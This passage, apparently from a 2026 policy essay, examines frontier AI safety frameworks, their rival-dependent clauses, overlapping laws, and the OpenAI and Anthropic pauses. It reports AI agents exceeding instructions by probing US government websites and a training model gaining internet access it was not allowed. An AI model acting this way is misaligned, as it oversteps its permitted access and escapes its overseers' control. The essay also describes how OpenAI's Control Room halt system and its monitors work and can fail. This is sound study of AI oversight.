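Models that cross that threshold count as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then get an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. An appendix also sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

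| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

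Anthropic's commitments to delay don't apply in a close race with even one careless rival, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. It then promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. This is probably the most common situation, and a shock makes it more likely. A funding crisis might lead one rival to cut its safety team, and a war might stop companies from sharing information about their safeguards.

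Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, and each has an 80% chance of showing that its models are safe (the numbers are invented). If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 41%. If a crisis lowers each rival's chance to 50%, that falls to 6%. Each additional company makes it less likely that all of them will succeed, as with suppliers refusing the Pentagon.

### How one company's lapse could spread

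In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, admit the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework had a vaguer version in 2025, which warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

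Clauses like these link safeguards that would otherwise be separate. In another invented example, five companies each have a 5% chance of weakening their safeguards in a given crisis. If they decide independently, all five weaken them about once in 3.2 million crises. If the other four always follow the first to weaken, all five do so in about 23% of crises, which is the chance that at least one would weaken on its own. If each of the others follows only half the time, all five weaken in about 1.6% of crises, some 50,000 times as often as if they decided independently. Real companies would respond to one another by degrees.

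OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's limits the damage. If a group of companies all kept this promise, their safeguards could fall toward the level of the weakest developer's, but not below it. None of them could start the decline, because each can lower its safeguards only after another developer does. But the weakest developer isn't bound by this promise, and a shock could lead it to lower its safeguards first. A company might also misjudge a secretive rival and lower its own safeguards in response to a lapse that never happened.

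Anthropic says it ties its commitments to what rivals do because society faces the total risk from all developers. It argues that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

A rival's bad behavior is a much better excuse for relaxing a filter on users' questions than for relaxing the monitoring of a company's own models. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, a second model that gives the same help adds little risk. But if two companies each have a 1% chance of losing control of a model, the second company adds almost a full percentage point of risk. Anthropic's appendix and OpenAI's "more protective" condition don't distinguish between these two cases.

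Companies can also copy improvements, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Anthropic also credits its original framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Imitation probably raises the average standard in good times, but it also makes companies' safeguards rise and fall together, which makes joint failure more likely.

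### What the laws add

Three laws now overlap with these frameworks. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and they can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
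| Status on December 5, 2026 | Act's duties in force since August 2025; EU power to fine since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Minimum staffing or continuity plan | No number, but "appropriate" staff, money and computing power | No | No |
| Rule for when monitoring is down | No specific rule; reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No specific rule; reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No specific rule; reports within 72 hours |
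| Effect of rivals or governments | Companies must disclose whether outsiders influence decisions to proceed | Companies may revise their frameworks if they publish the reasons | Similar to California |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Companies must describe how they use them; no compulsory audit | No compulsory audit; a new state office |
| Test of joint failure | No, but a safety margin in case safeguards work less well than expected | No | No |

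The European code is the most demanding of these documents, and its rule on resources comes closest to a staffing requirement. A company that laid off most of its monitoring team might struggle to show that its remaining resources were appropriate, as the rule requires. The code is voluntary, but the duties in the underlying Act are binding. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

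In all three systems, the duty to report begins with an incident. A week-long monitor outage that caused no visible harm would not normally count as one, so the authorities might learn of a weakened safety layer only after something else had also gone wrong. Nuclear operators, by contrast, must report the loss of important safety equipment even if nothing leaks.

Another weakness of California's law as a separate layer is that each company writes the safety framework it must follow. The law requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If competition leads a company to loosen its framework, its legal duty loosens too. The law still makes it harder to ignore a published rule in secret, and it protects employees who report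 serious dangers.

Companies can reduce this dependence by keeping legal commitments separate from voluntary ones. Anthropic sets out its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy need not change its legal obligations to California. OpenAI also has a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

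The two regulators with rules in force have different staff, budgets and politics, so a US government shutdown would not directly disable either. But both depend largely on what companies tell them, and a company too short of staff to run its monitors properly would probably also file its reports late.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has shown that a developer can halt work on its models, whatever the documents require. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company stopped that run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, IANS reported. OpenAI says the whole pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

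The public learned of the wider pause on September 25. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to need to pause again as AI developed.

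Three days later, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

These decisions cost money and were not a response to any rival's pause. Anthropic had argued in August that its safeguards made pausing unnecessary. So a company can slow down alone, at least for 11 days. The pauses are weaker evidence that a framework can force a company to stop, because OpenAI's leaders chose to stop after embarrassing failures that had become public or soon would.

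OpenAI has since made stopping easier. Its Control Room system gives each research job permission to run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of a job that should stop.
2. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software checks whether it still has permission.
3. If Control Room has withdrawn permission, the software refuses the request.

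Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them, though OpenAI wants to make it immediate. Control Room also fails closed if someone disables or tampers with it.

These steps protect well against a failure of the halt system, but less obviously against a failure of the monitor. A broken monitor doesn't flag anything, so a dangerous job would keep its permission unless a separate rule withdrew it. The concern is practical, since Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, lists an alert that failed to produce the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for changing its procedures.

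Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Models that customers use have separate shutdown arrangements, so the strictest fail-closed rule doesn't apply to them.

### A delay without an incident

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay on the decision. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

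That makes Anthropic's six-week delay a better test of caution than OpenAI's pause. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

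Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei presented the essay as a sequel to a September call for a slowdown. The essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei opposes stopping development entirely, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

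Critics welcomed the steps but doubted they were large enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because smaller-scale research would continue in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

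A six-week delay can still be useful if the company uses it to fix a specific weakness. The delay would be most valuable just before a shock, because a company that has already secured its model weights does not have to do so during a war.

Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which work on site in a secure environment and follow rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Evaluators with daily access could notice a weakened monitor long before the next risk report. But both arrangements are voluntary, and a pandemic that closed the office would keep evaluators out along with the staff.

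### Would a pause survive a war or a funding crisis?

Both companies slowed down in good conditions, when they had plenty of investment and the US government was not asking them to hurry. Even so, President Trump rejected any slowdown imposed by the government. Days after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

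A war with China would make a pause much harder to defend. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and a war would make that concern more urgent. The US government might also refuse to allow a pause. It has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions, and a developer's halt system does not protect against an official order to keep going.

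However, a military that relied on AI would not want it to behave in wartime as OpenAI's agents did when they probed the websites of the government's own agencies. It might well support stopping a model that ignored its instructions, but it would have less patience with a delay like Anthropic's, which no incident had prompted.

A funding crisis would work differently, because a company must keep paying for staff and rented chips during a pause while the delayed release brings in no revenue. OpenAI's 11-day pause was about 3% of a year, and Anthropic's six weeks are about 12%. A company with years of cash can afford either, but one that needs a new model to attract its next investors may not be able to afford even the shorter pause. The Next Web reported that both companies were heading for stock market listings in 2026, and public shareholders may be less tolerant of delays once share prices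 are falling.

A crash could also force a company to delay training. Whether the delay makes the next model safer depends on what the staff do in the meantime. In a comment on a LessWrong post about a training delay, RogerDearnaley points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A company that had just laid off its safety researchers would start the next run later but no better prepared.
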